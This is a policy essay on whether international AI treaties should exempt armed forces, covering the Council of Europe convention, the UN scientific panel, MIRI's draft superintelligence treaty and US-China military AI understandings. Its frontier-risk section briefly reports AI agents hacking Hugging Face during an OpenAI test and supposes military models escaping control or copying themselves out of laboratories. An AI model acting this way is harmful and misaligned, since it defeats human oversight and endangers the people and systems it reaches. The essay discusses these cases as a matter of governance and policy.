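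The Council of Europe's talks involved a wider group. According to the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), the Council's governing committee opened them to the EU and eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Israel, Japan, Australia and the Holy See. Stoyanova recounts that the planners had already chosen a framework convention, a loose form of treaty, partly because they thought states would be more willing to join one.

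By December 2023 nobody was proposing to cover national security in full. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published that month offers four versions of the exemption:

- Option A frees a state from applying the convention when it protects "essential national security interests", if it respects international law and democratic institutions.
- Option A2 is much the same but leaves out democratic institutions.
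- Option B preserves a state's ability to take whatever measures "it determines are necessary", consistent with its obligations under international law.
- Option C lets a state restrict provisions of the convention only where its AI activities "are necessary to protect essential national security interests" and comply with international law.

B and C differ greatly because B lets the state decide for itself what is necessary, while C makes necessity a condition that somebody else could in principle examine. In February 2024, the Italian news agency ANSA (2024) still listed the exemption among the unresolved points. The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe then proposed to limit states' use of the exemption, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*, but ministers adopted the convention in May 2024 with the broad exemption. The final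 clause is closest to A, but it drops "essential" and replaces "if" with the softer "with the understanding that".

National defence caused less disagreement, at least on paper. The December draft has only one proposal on defence, which is to exclude it altogether. The European Commission (2025) points out that the organisation's statute excludes defence from its remit, so the negotiators would have had difficulty covering armed forces even if every government had wanted to.

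The public evidence doesn't establish that the security exemptions were a United States demand. Stoyanova found that the published papers from the plenary meetings don't show any state's position, and the drafting sessions were confidential. In the American threat that did become public, in January 2024, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain said they would not sign if the treaty applied to private companies, as Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports. They largely succeeded, since each state may now choose how to deal with companies. Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* attributes the bargaining over companies to the need to keep Canada, Japan and the United States on board, and mentions the broad national security carve-out alongside it.

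### How the UN limit hardened

UN negotiators introduced the limit on covering military AI late in their talks on the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, then quickly widened it. States began consultations on the two bodies in January 2025 and had reached a fifth reading of the first draft by 12 May, according to the timetable on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* page. The second revision, from June 2025, still used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states had decided to create the two bodies. Nothing in that draft stopped the panel from studying military AI.

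The third revision of the UN General Assembly text came out on 24 June, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). It applies the limit to the resolution itself, which "focuses on" AI outside the military domain and "does not touch" its development or use for military purposes. A determined panel could have argued that this focus did not prohibit it from examining a military programme whose failure would endanger civilians.

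The fourth revision of the UN General Assembly draft makes this argument much harder to support. It states that the resolution, "as well as the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", is limited to the non-military domain, and adds that they "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes". The Assembly kept this wording in August. Over two revisions, a phrase that had described an older agreement became a restriction on what the Panel's forty scientists may study. The drafts don't show which governments asked for the change.

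### Whether the exemptions won support

If exemptions help a treaty win adoption, the Council of Europe's AI convention should be a good example, since it has one for national security and another for defence. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the EU, fifteen Council of Europe members (among them Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine), and five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay).

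The database lists only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. No individual state has ratified the convention, whatever the size of its army. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, so it is not yet in force.

The best evidence for the claim is that the United States and Israel signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024. Neither seems likely to put its forces under a European human rights treaty. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group said the convention would not affect how Israel uses AI to select and attack targets in Gaza. Reiners meant this as a criticism, but it also helps explain how Israel could sign.

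Other signatures fit the claim less well. Iceland and Liechtenstein signed although they have no armies to exempt. Costa Rica, which also has no army, took part in the talks but has not signed. Argentina, Australia, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not signed either, although they could have had the same exemptions as the United States. Reiners thought the EU signed in order to "internationalise the AI Act", a goal unrelated to defence. For the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain, a better-documented explanation is that they signed because they won flexibility on private companies, an issue over which they had threatened to stay out. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* traces the treaty's opt-out for companies to the United States and its non-European allies. The security exemption may also have been essential to these five countries,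 but none of their public statements from the talks shows this.

The AI Act is even weaker evidence. It shows that EU governments wanted the exclusion and had the votes to get it, but not how many of them would have stayed out of a treaty without one. A treaty binds only the states that join, while an EU regulation binds every member state, including any that voted against it.

The exemption appeared at first to have worked very well at the UN, but any of several other changes to the text could also have persuaded some governments. The General Assembly's record confirms that it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025, and the United States did not block it. Besides changing the military limit, negotiators had since the second revision added open-source AI to the Dialogue's subjects, specified help for countries with little computing power, and capped the number of panel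 members from any one country. They had also weakened the follow-up. The third revision planned a further resolution on AI governance and the fourth planned negotiations on a declaration, but the adopted text only provides for consultations on "common understandings".

The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarises the speeches that followed, which point to the other changes. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted help building AI capacity and a real say in governance, and noted the bloc's "considerable flexibility" in the talks. Denmark, speaking for the EU, welcomed the panel's scientific independence. No speaker in the summary welcomed the military limit. That isn't conclusive, since a government that has quietly secured a concession has little reason to advertise it.

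The consensus ended six months later, when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the forty names by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing the expert's links to a state-owned bank. The summary does not explain Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

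The United States objected to much more than the choice of panel members. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine "economic and strategic competition". The Inquirer also quotes the objection that Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, along with a complaint about how the members were chosen. The United States opposed the panel even though it could not have studied American weapons. The representative also told the UN to concentrate on its core missions, including international peace and security, even though the resolution excludes a closely related subject from the panel's work.

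So the exemption did not secure American support for the panel. It may have secured American silence in August 2025, but the administration and the exemption were the same both times.

Governments ask for these exemptions almost whenever they negotiate about AI. They widened the one in the AI Act, put four versions into the Council of Europe draft, and tightened theirs twice in one summer at the UN. An international agreement that covered armed forces fully would probably lose some of the states it most needs. But the record gives no reason to think the exemption has to be a blanket one. Negotiators were still considering Option C in December 2023, so at least some of them thought a test of necessity was worth discussing. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether including it would have stopped any states from signing.

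Extending any of this to red lines requires a further guess. The convention restates human rights duties that states mostly had already, and the UN resolution set up a panel and a yearly meeting. A ban on certain frontier models would require a military power to give up far more. Such a state would presumably insist harder on an exemption, and might refuse to sign even with one.

### How civilian rules reach exempt armed forces

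An exemption doesn't insulate armed forces from civilian rules, which is the subject of Cheverton's paper. She accepts that the most wide-ranging civilian frameworks exempt military uses, but calls the boundaries of such exemptions "at best" porous when the technology is dual-use. PrimerAI, which sells AI software to defence customers, sponsored the paper; the Atlantic Council says that its donors do not determine its conclusions.

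Civilian law can change which products armed forces are able to buy. If a rule on general-purpose models leads a laboratory to drop a capability, a ministry that builds on the laboratory's model loses it too, even though the ministry's own use is exempt. Limits on police AI can similarly affect intelligence agencies, because tools for covert surveillance or counterterrorism cost more when the police can't buy them as well. Privacy and copyright law can restrict the data that developers train on, and rules on moving data across borders can make it harder for allies to build a system together. Courts may also apply civilian liability rules to armed forces outside military operations, for instance in contract disputes.

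Cheverton concludes that relying on exemptions "is likely to prove ineffective at best" and could seriously limit what the United States and its allies gain from military AI. She wants defence officials and their suppliers to join the debate on civilian rules, which they have mostly stayed out of. She also wants them to align military technical standards with civilian ones as far as possible and to adopt civilian tools for assessing risk and assuring safety, because this would save money and make systems easier to combine. She does not propose abolishing the exemptions.

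Her argument partly supports the case for exemption. If armies buy much of their AI from companies bound by civilian rules, a civilian treaty would make some military AI safer even with armed forces exempt. But her argument also weakens the political case, because a defence ministry that reads her paper will see that exempting its own forces is not enough. Suppose a treaty forbids commercial laboratories to train the cyber model from the earlier example. The exempt ministry may lawfully use such a model but has nobody to buy it from. It would then press its government either to reject the treaty or to extend the exemption to its suppliers, which include some of the laboratories the treaty is meant to control.

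## The case for covering armed forces

Human rights groups and people worried about frontier models both want red lines to cover armed forces, but for different reasons. Human rights groups fear what governments do to people with AI, and how easily a government can escape a rule by calling its work national security. They would accept an exemption with conditions. People worried about frontier models think a system nobody can control is dangerous whoever built it, which leaves little room for any exemption.

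### The human rights argument

Under the European Convention on Human Rights, restrictions made for national security must be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents NGOs at the Council of Europe, wanted the same tests to apply under the Council's AI convention because it covers the same rights. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* gives drafters two options. They could leave national security out of the text, so that the AI convention would apply as normal and national courts would weigh security against rights under the existing treaties. Or they could name national security as a ground for restricting particular rights, subject to those tests.

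Governments can answer that the European Convention on Human Rights still applies to whatever the AI convention exempts. CINGO replies that the human rights convention doesn't bind countries outside the Council of Europe, which can also join the AI convention. The United States, Canada, Israel and Japan have since signed the AI convention, and none of them is under the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights. All four have joined the UN's covenant on civil and political rights, which contains similar tests but has no court.

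Fanucci and Connolly, in *What are the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, make the case for covering armed forces by name. They wrote for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the campaign Stop Killer Robots while governments were still negotiating both laws. They wanted no blanket exemption for military, defence or national security AI, and they wanted governments to assess the human rights impact of such systems before and throughout their use. Much military AI, they point out, isn't a weapon. Armed forces use or could use AI to sort job applicants, train pilots, map terrain and recognise faces at borders. A hiring tool can discriminate in a ministry just as it can in a bank, and the law of war doesn't help the rejected applicant. (The final AI Act covers a ministry's hiring software, but the Council of Europe's convention may not.)

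Supporters of covering armed forces cite Pegasus as their main example of abuse. The Israeli company NSO Group sold this phone-hacking software to governments for security and police work, and some of them used it on dissidents, lawyers and journalists. This is good evidence that a security label is a poor guide to who the targets will be, but weaker evidence that a necessity test would protect them. Hungary and Poland both bought Pegasus when they were already parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a necessity test, but the test is of little use to people who don't know their phones have been hacked.

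The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national parliamentarians, took a milder position. According to CAIDP, it wanted to narrow the security exemption, require exempt activities to comply with international human rights law, and allow states to ban AI uses incompatible with human rights. CAIDP's account mentions national security but not national defence. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law had also left some defence operations outside its own proposed amendment to the AI Act. Most of the human rights campaign has been about intelligence services and police, and its case for covering armies is weaker.

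### What a conditional exemption would require

Suppose a treaty forbids AI mass surveillance of public places but allows exceptions for national defence that pass the human rights tests. An army wants to run face recognition across a city near the front to find saboteurs. It would need a public law setting out roughly when the state may do this, though the law wouldn't have to disclose where the cameras are. It would have to show that checkpoints and ordinary police work wouldn't be enough. It would also have to keep the measure proportionate, perhaps by watching only certain districts, stopping when the danger passes and deleting the faces of passers-by. A judge or panel outside the army would need the power to refuse permission, if necessary in a closed hearing.

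Courts do give governments some latitude here, which European lawyers call the margin of appreciation. CINGO cites the 1976 judgment *Handyside v UK* to show that this latitude has limits. But that case was about an allegedly obscene schoolbook, and judges tend to defer more when a government invokes national security.

A deeper problem is that necessity tests make exceptions depend on what the state would gain, while a red line should hold regardless of what anyone would gain by crossing it. Human rights law avoids this contradiction by letting states restrict some rights, such as privacy, when necessary, but banning torture even in war. Drafters could similarly allow conditional exceptions to a limit on surveillance but none to a limit on systems that copy themselves.

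The cyber model from the earlier example is a hard case for this scheme. A ministry could argue that it needs a model that attacks networks by itself because its rival has one. The rival could make the same argument, and both claims would be true. A necessity test does little to restrict a weapon whose main justification is that the other side has it, unless someone can judge both claims together.

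### The Russia – Traffic in Transit ruling

In April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel rejected the view, common among governments, that no outsider can judge their security needs. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia by road and rail to Central Asia. Russia relied on the security exception in the WTO's main agreement on trade in goods, which allows a state to take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain listed circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. Russia argued that these words let it alone decide whether the exception applied, so the panel had no power to review its decision. The United States, which was not a party to the dispute, took much the same view.

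The panel held that it could decide whether there was a war or an emergency, because that was a question of fact. Russia could mostly decide for itself what its essential interests were and what it needed to do to protect them. But it had to identify those interests in good faith and in enough detail to be credible, and its measures had to have some plausible connection with the emergency. The more obvious the emergency, the less a state has to explain. The panel found that relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly were an emergency and that the restrictions were not too remote from it. Russia therefore won on the exception, but the panel rejected its argument that nobody could review its use of the exception.

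A panel can therefore review even a clause that seems to leave everything to the state, without making the state reveal many secrets. The review is light, though. A red lines panel that followed this approach could reject an exemption claimed in peacetime for spying on a protest movement, but it could hardly reject one claimed for the cyber model during a war.

The ruling also depended on the exception's wording, which lists the circumstances in which a state may use it and so gave the panel something to check. Option B in the Council of Europe's 2023 draft had no such list. It protected whatever measures a state "determines are necessary", so a panel would have had little to examine except the state's good faith. Drafters should also be careful about copying the WTO's list, because it includes trade carried on "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment".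 In an AI treaty, that wording might exempt any commercial laboratory with a defence contract.

A state may still refuse to accept a panel's ruling. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium that the United States had defended on national security grounds. The United States rejected the rulings and denied that the WTO had any authority to review its security decisions. It would probably respond the same way to a red lines treaty that relied on a panel to judge the Pentagon's claims.

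### The frontier risk argument

The frontier risk argument is about losing control of the AI, so it would apply even to an army that respected everyone's rights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed version. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The paper uses "superintelligence" for AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, while its draft treaty legally defines the term as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Neither definition depends on who owns the system. Applying the argument to military exemptions requires three premises.

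**An uncontrolled system is as dangerous in a military laboratory as in a commercial one.** Developers train a modern model with an automated process that sets billions of numbers inside it, instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the model's goals from those numbers or edit them by hand to give it better goals. A defence laboratory that trains models this way has the same problem. Failures can also begin before a model has any customers. Aguirre (2026) recalls in *Statement* that in the summer of 2026 AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that OpenAI was running.

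The best objection to covering armed forces is that they are better at securing their models. They have isolated networks and vetted staff, and they don't offer their models to the public. These precautions probably reduce theft and misuse. They help less with a cyber weapon, which has to be connected to a network to be used, and secrecy means that fewer outsiders find out when a test goes wrong. States also can't rely on existing military agreements to fill the gap an exemption would leave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that current arms control is unprepared for what frontier models will bring to warfare.

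Someone who thinks superintelligence is harmless or far off has no reason to accept this argument. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Asked to assume that AI would come to outperform people at every task, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more. Someone who accepts that a military model could escape may still doubt that a treaty is the way to stop it. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's Nate Soares, makes the best-known case for a ban. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book's argument for a treaty, and for having one now, is far less developed than its argument for the danger.

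**An exemption draws dangerous work into the exempt sector.** If a treaty stops companies but not defence ministries from training certain models, researchers who want to continue that work can legally do so only for a defence ministry. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so a rich ministry could hire a good share of them. According to Fanucci and Connolly, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law similarly predicted that systems banned under the AI Act could come back "recycled" for national security.

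So far this is a prediction, and the objection to it is largely about cost. Companies train huge models because they can sell them to the public, but a ministry would have to pay the full cost of a model it couldn't sell. That would deter most countries, but perhaps not the United States or China. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state AI facilities probably don't exist today, but that governments may build them once they see how superintelligence would affect their power.

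A small exempt facility would also be enough to defeat some of the proposed limits. The MIRI draft forbids any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Running at half their top speed, 1,600 H100s, a powerful AI chip made by Nvidia, would reach that limit in about a week, ignoring the losses that come from linking so many together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,600 would cost about $50 million at the same price, which is not much for a defence ministry. A run of that size wouldn't produce a superintelligence (the chatbot model DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much computation), but an exempt ministry would have no reason to stop at that size.

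**Rivals won't stop developing advanced AI if each suspects the other's military of continuing.** Scher and colleagues write that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips. A military exemption worsens this distrust because it makes the project each side fears legal. Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

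One objection is that an agreement covering armed forces wouldn't remove suspicion between governments, since a government that intends to cheat can still sign it. Scher and colleagues accept that secret projects backed by member states are among the main ways their proposed agreement could fail. Suspicion is therefore a reason to cover armed forces only if the parties can check on them, because otherwise dishonest governments would continue the prohibited work after honest ones had stopped.

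Another objection comes from the test ban treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union went on developing bombs through underground tests, and the treaty survived. States can evidently accept a large military gap in an agreement when they know about it and think it tolerable. Scher and colleagues would answer that a superintelligence, unlike one more underground test, would be intolerable, which is why they want to prevent its creation "even once". This seems right if their view of the danger is right. For lesser dangers, such as models that help criminals break into banks, the test ban looks like the better guide, and a treaty with a military gap could still do some good.

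### What MIRI's draft treaty would require of armed forces

The MIRI draft has no exception for armed forces in its main prohibition or in its articles on training and the location of chips. Under Article I, no party may develop superintelligence "by any means". Article IV forbids each state to conduct training runs above the limit or to permit anyone else in its jurisdiction to do so. The exceptions it names are civilian: safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The head of the treaty's technical body could add other activities that seem safe, but the United States and China, the first members of its governing council, could each veto the addition. A military exception would therefore need the consent of both.

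Under the draft, a defence ministry would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared sites open to inspectors. It would also have to register the chips' type, number and location, and their serial numbers where available. Before any training run of more than 10²² operations, it would have to show the technical body all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. A Pentagon laboratory would therefore need a Chinese official's written consent to train even a fairly small model. The inspectors couldn't take data away, and the draft provides for supervised and logged access to protect secrets, but it is hard to imagine either military accepting these terms today.

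In another respect, the draft restricts armed forces surprisingly little. It mainly limits the creation of more capable models and lets people keep running existing ones in monitored data centres. If the laboratory in the earlier example had trained its cyber model before the treaty took effect, those limits alone wouldn't stop the ministry from using it to attack foreign networks, though the ministry wouldn't get the next model. A treaty can therefore cover every army without disarming it or restricting most of what it now does with AI.

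Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the United States would give up its lead in AI, and that inspections might leak sensitive information. They also accept that the political will for it doesn't exist, and that the permanent members of the UN Security Council would join only if it suited their security and economic interests. They therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Enforcement would be harder still. Under the agreement, countries could respond to a forbidden project with sanctions first and then disrupt it by other means. For a nuclear power's military laboratory, that could mean sabotage or worse.

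*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft of this kind, proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. Those models are awkward to combine on this point because the nuclear treaty lets five states keep their weapons, while the chemical treaty doesn't let any member keep them.

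### The calls of September 2026

Public calls for limits on AI have been much vaguer about armed forces than the MIRI draft. In *HRC63*, a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk (2026), said that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He asked the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on red lines with independent verification. He didn't mention armed forces in this part of the speech, but earlier he had expressed horror at reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August, and had joined calls to prohibit weapons that kill without human involvement.

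Other officials made the same separation. In August, Hürriyet Daily News' *World must rein in autonomous weapons* reported that Guterres and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross had renewed their call for rules on autonomous weapons. That campaign was about weapons and had its own deadline. According to Aguirre, Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI and warned against killer robots in the same speech at the General Assembly on 22 September. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, not just military coverage, so dropping that coverage would not obviously have changed his mind.

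The leaders' call that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September doesn't mention armed forces, but its wording leaves room for them. The text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks companies for safety protocols, mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. These demands wouldn't apply to a defence ministry's own laboratory, which is not a company and may never release anything. But the text also requires AI in general to comply with international law, and it proposes an institution that would convene states when models cross capability thresholds, without specifying whose models. The institution could therefore respond to military models as well as commercial ones if its founders wanted it to.

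Campaigners have been just as reticent. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against dangerous AI, made four demands of governments in response to the week's speeches. Three of them, licensing, liability and exclusion from markets, apply to companies. He didn't specify whether the fourth, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself, would bind governments too. The institute has addressed armed forces in a separate campaign, cosponsoring a forum in New York on a treaty for autonomous weapons.

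None of these speakers asked for a military exemption either. Some may have been thinking of the companies that build nearly all frontier models. Others may have judged that naming armed forces would lose them supporters. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines have described making a similar choice about human extinction. After long hesitation, they left it out because they believed that most of the heads of state and organisations they wanted would otherwise have refused to sign. They wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which they see as the step before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction.

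Leaving out the word "extinction" was a small concession, because a limit that keeps AI under human control guards against extinction anyway. Leaving out armed forces also does little harm while the text is only an appeal, but it does much more once diplomats start drafting. For example, military AI dropped out of the remit of the UN's scientific panel within two revisions.

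## The case for separate agreements on military AI

If a general AI treaty leaves out armed forces, governments could still bind them through a few narrower promises, which defence officials would help to write. The UN already has "a clear separation" between military uses of AI and the problems that civilian AI poses, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Swedish research institute SIPRI. The General Assembly passes separate resolutions on military AI, and governments hold separate meetings about it.

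### Why separate talks might succeed

A general treaty on frontier AI would need dozens of members, but the worst military dangers, such as a nuclear exchange started by a software error, involve only a few states. Two presidents can make a promise about those dangers at a summit, without a drafting committee or a General Assembly vote.

Some limits also serve a state's own interests whatever its rival does. A state that keeps humans in charge of its nuclear weapons loses little if its rival secretly doesn't, because the rule mainly protects a state from its own software. A ban on training powerful models is different, because a state that obeys it while its rival cheats will fall behind. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar point about the understanding that Presidents Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026, saying that the two countries' race for AI supremacy would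 not affect it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Armed forces also know things about their work that diplomats don't. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, argue that armed forces mainly want to learn how to use AI safely and effectively, and that UN talks on binding rules risk losing touch with what is happening on the ground. Promises that officers helped to write would be more likely to fit how a command post works. (Horowitz worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon under President Biden, so he knows the subject well but is also judging policies he helped to shape.)

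Narrow promises are also easier to reconcile with secrecy. A state can promise that a human will approve every nuclear launch without revealing how its warning software works. Separate agreements let the civilian treaty go ahead without waiting for armed forces to agree.

The best evidence for this position comes from September 2026, when the United States agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents in the same week that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. So an administration that won't accept global rules may still make a deal with its main rival.

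### What the United States and China have promised each other

Presidents Biden and Xi made the first of these promises when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and added that their countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The Lima promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information that leads to it. A president might have six minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of incoming missiles. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, even if the warning was wrong and there was no time to check it. The two leaders also did not define "human control" or provide a way for each side to verify that the other was maintaining it.

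The next agreement followed Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the words of Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House's version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical, except that it uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI. An agreement had seemed unlikely on the morning of 24 September, when Trump said that both countries wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026).

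Neither version defines "incident". The term could cover a commercial agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's network, a military drone that strays over a border, or a model that copies itself out of a laboratory. The two versions also don't specify who will answer at each end, how quickly, or whether a government must report its own accidents. The published wording doesn't give the channel a military role, although some coverage compared it to the nuclear hotline.

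In a separate item of the September outcome, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum "on crisis communication and prevention" as soon as possible. Xinhua lists this item after the eight main outcomes and doesn't mention AI in it. The memorandum was still under negotiation in mid-November, and divisions within the US administration were slowing it down, according to *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), a Russian summary of South China Morning Post reporting.

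Such a channel could still be very useful in a crisis, because it could let a government explain that an attack was an accident before the other side retaliates, but it doesn't limit what either side builds. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up. Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more doubtful. She said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competing with each other, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

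### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The following day Bessent announced on the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
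- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision, the second only major actions, and the third only the launch of major operations. If an officer orders the launch of 500 drones that then choose their own targets, the operation satisfies the third version because a human was involved in the launch, but it probably breaks the first because no human took part in deciding whom to attack. The defence ministry in the earlier cyber example could likewise have an officer approve a break-in and leave the rest to the model.

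"Major" and "involved" are undefined. A cyberattack that shuts down one port might count as major to the country that owns the port and as minor to the country that ordered it. "Involved" could mean that a person chose the target, had the power to cancel the attack, or only watched it on a screen.

It is also unclear how far China shares Bessent's account, since he cited no joint text. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but it doesn't say that Trump agreed or mention military decisions. Bessent may have described the conversation correctly, because governments often publish only part of what their leaders discuss. But a state could easily deny making the promise later. Trump told the American network NBC that it was good to have "at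 least minimum guardrails" and that the leaders "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

On the same day, Trump and Xi issued a declaration with President Putin of Russia. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the talks and made no arms control commitments. Still, the promise is some progress, because China has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'. The talks would be an obvious place to extend the Lima promise to Russia.

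### More precise limits from outside government

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University are among the researchers who want the US and Chinese governments to adopt more specific limits on military AI. The proposals come from "track-two" talks, in which experts from both countries meet unofficially and pass their ideas to officials. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes Jiang's proposal in the most detail. The proposal would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. It would also create separate protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. The two countries would set up a military hotline for AI incidents and agree on a definition of "meaningful human control".

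Jiang wants the shared definition because without it, both governments could use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy, which is roughly what the Shenzhen wording allows. The case for the hotline is that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too fast for people to intervene. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone had worked out what happened.

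The ban on attacking nuclear command systems goes further than anything the two governments have announced, and it would affect how a ministry builds a cyber model. A model that moves through foreign networks on its own could enter a nuclear command network without being ordered to. To comply, the ministry would have to make the model recognise such networks and stay out, or keep a person in charge of every step. The ban would therefore limit how the model behaves as well as how the ministry uses it.

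Neither government has adopted the proposals. Both are wary of measures that could slow their own AI development. The News International notes that China has made AI part of its arms control bureaucracy, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for it.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

The United States once led the wider effort, proposing the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration isn't legally binding, but endorsing states agree, among other things, to review the legality of their weapons, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

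The first version also included a commitment to human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would have covered the warning system in the example above, which the Lima promise doesn't cover. The final version, from November 2023, left the commitment out.

The declaration's current status is unclear. The United States does not appear to have renounced it, but Horowitz and Kahn refer to the training and assistance "previously done" under it and suggest that other countries take over this work. It therefore seems that the declaration remains formally in place but the programme around it has stalled.

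The other countries they have in mind are those that run the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands held the first in 2023 and South Korea the second in 2024, and about sixty states endorsed the closing document each time. China endorsed the first document but not the second. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Canada, France, Germany, Britain, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

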